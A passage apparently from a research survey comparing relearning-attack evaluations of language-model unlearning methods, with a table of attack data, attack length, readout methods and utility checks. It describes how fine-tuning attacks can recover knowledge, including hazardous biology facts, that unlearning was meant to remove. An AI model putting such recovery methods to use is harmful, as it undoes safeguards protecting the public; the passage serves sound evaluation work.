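- If the test used only multiple choice, accuracy stays near or below chance while free answers, repeated samples or probes reveal the facts. Accuracy may also change when the tester shuffles the options.

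A small relearning gap can also mean that the model forgot little, as with the model to which Chen and colleagues only added noise.

### What the published tests include

The table compares the main relearning tests for four methods. Xiao and colleagues do not report searching over learning rates for the attacker, and Chen and colleagues use a single rate of 0.00001 for their standard attacks. Even the most detailed of these tests may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could recover. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested for knowledge in the most ways, while Wu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions.

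| Check | MRP | MCU | PARS | Forget-Retain Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack data | Two related categories of biology questions | Four fifths of the forget set | A small part of the forget set | Retain set, forget set, and both together |
| Facts tested after the attack | A separate category | The remaining fifth of the forget set | The forget set | The forget set |
| Attack length | Up to five epochs | 30 or 100 epochs, with the highest smoothed accuracy | 75 steps on TOFU | One epoch, with up to ten in one experiment |
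| Changes to the defence | Unclear whether $Q$ was trainable | No inserted module; a second attack copies the original activations | No inserted module | No inserted module |
| Reference model | None in the relearning test | None | None for the probes | Retrained model on TOFU |
| Ways of reading out knowledge | Multiple choice | Probability of the correct option | Free answers, 64 samples per question, generative probes | Word-for-word completion on TOFU, multiple choice on WMDP |
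| Utility | Retain accuracy during the attack | MMLU and WikiText after unlearning | Retain accuracy after unlearning | Before and after the attack |
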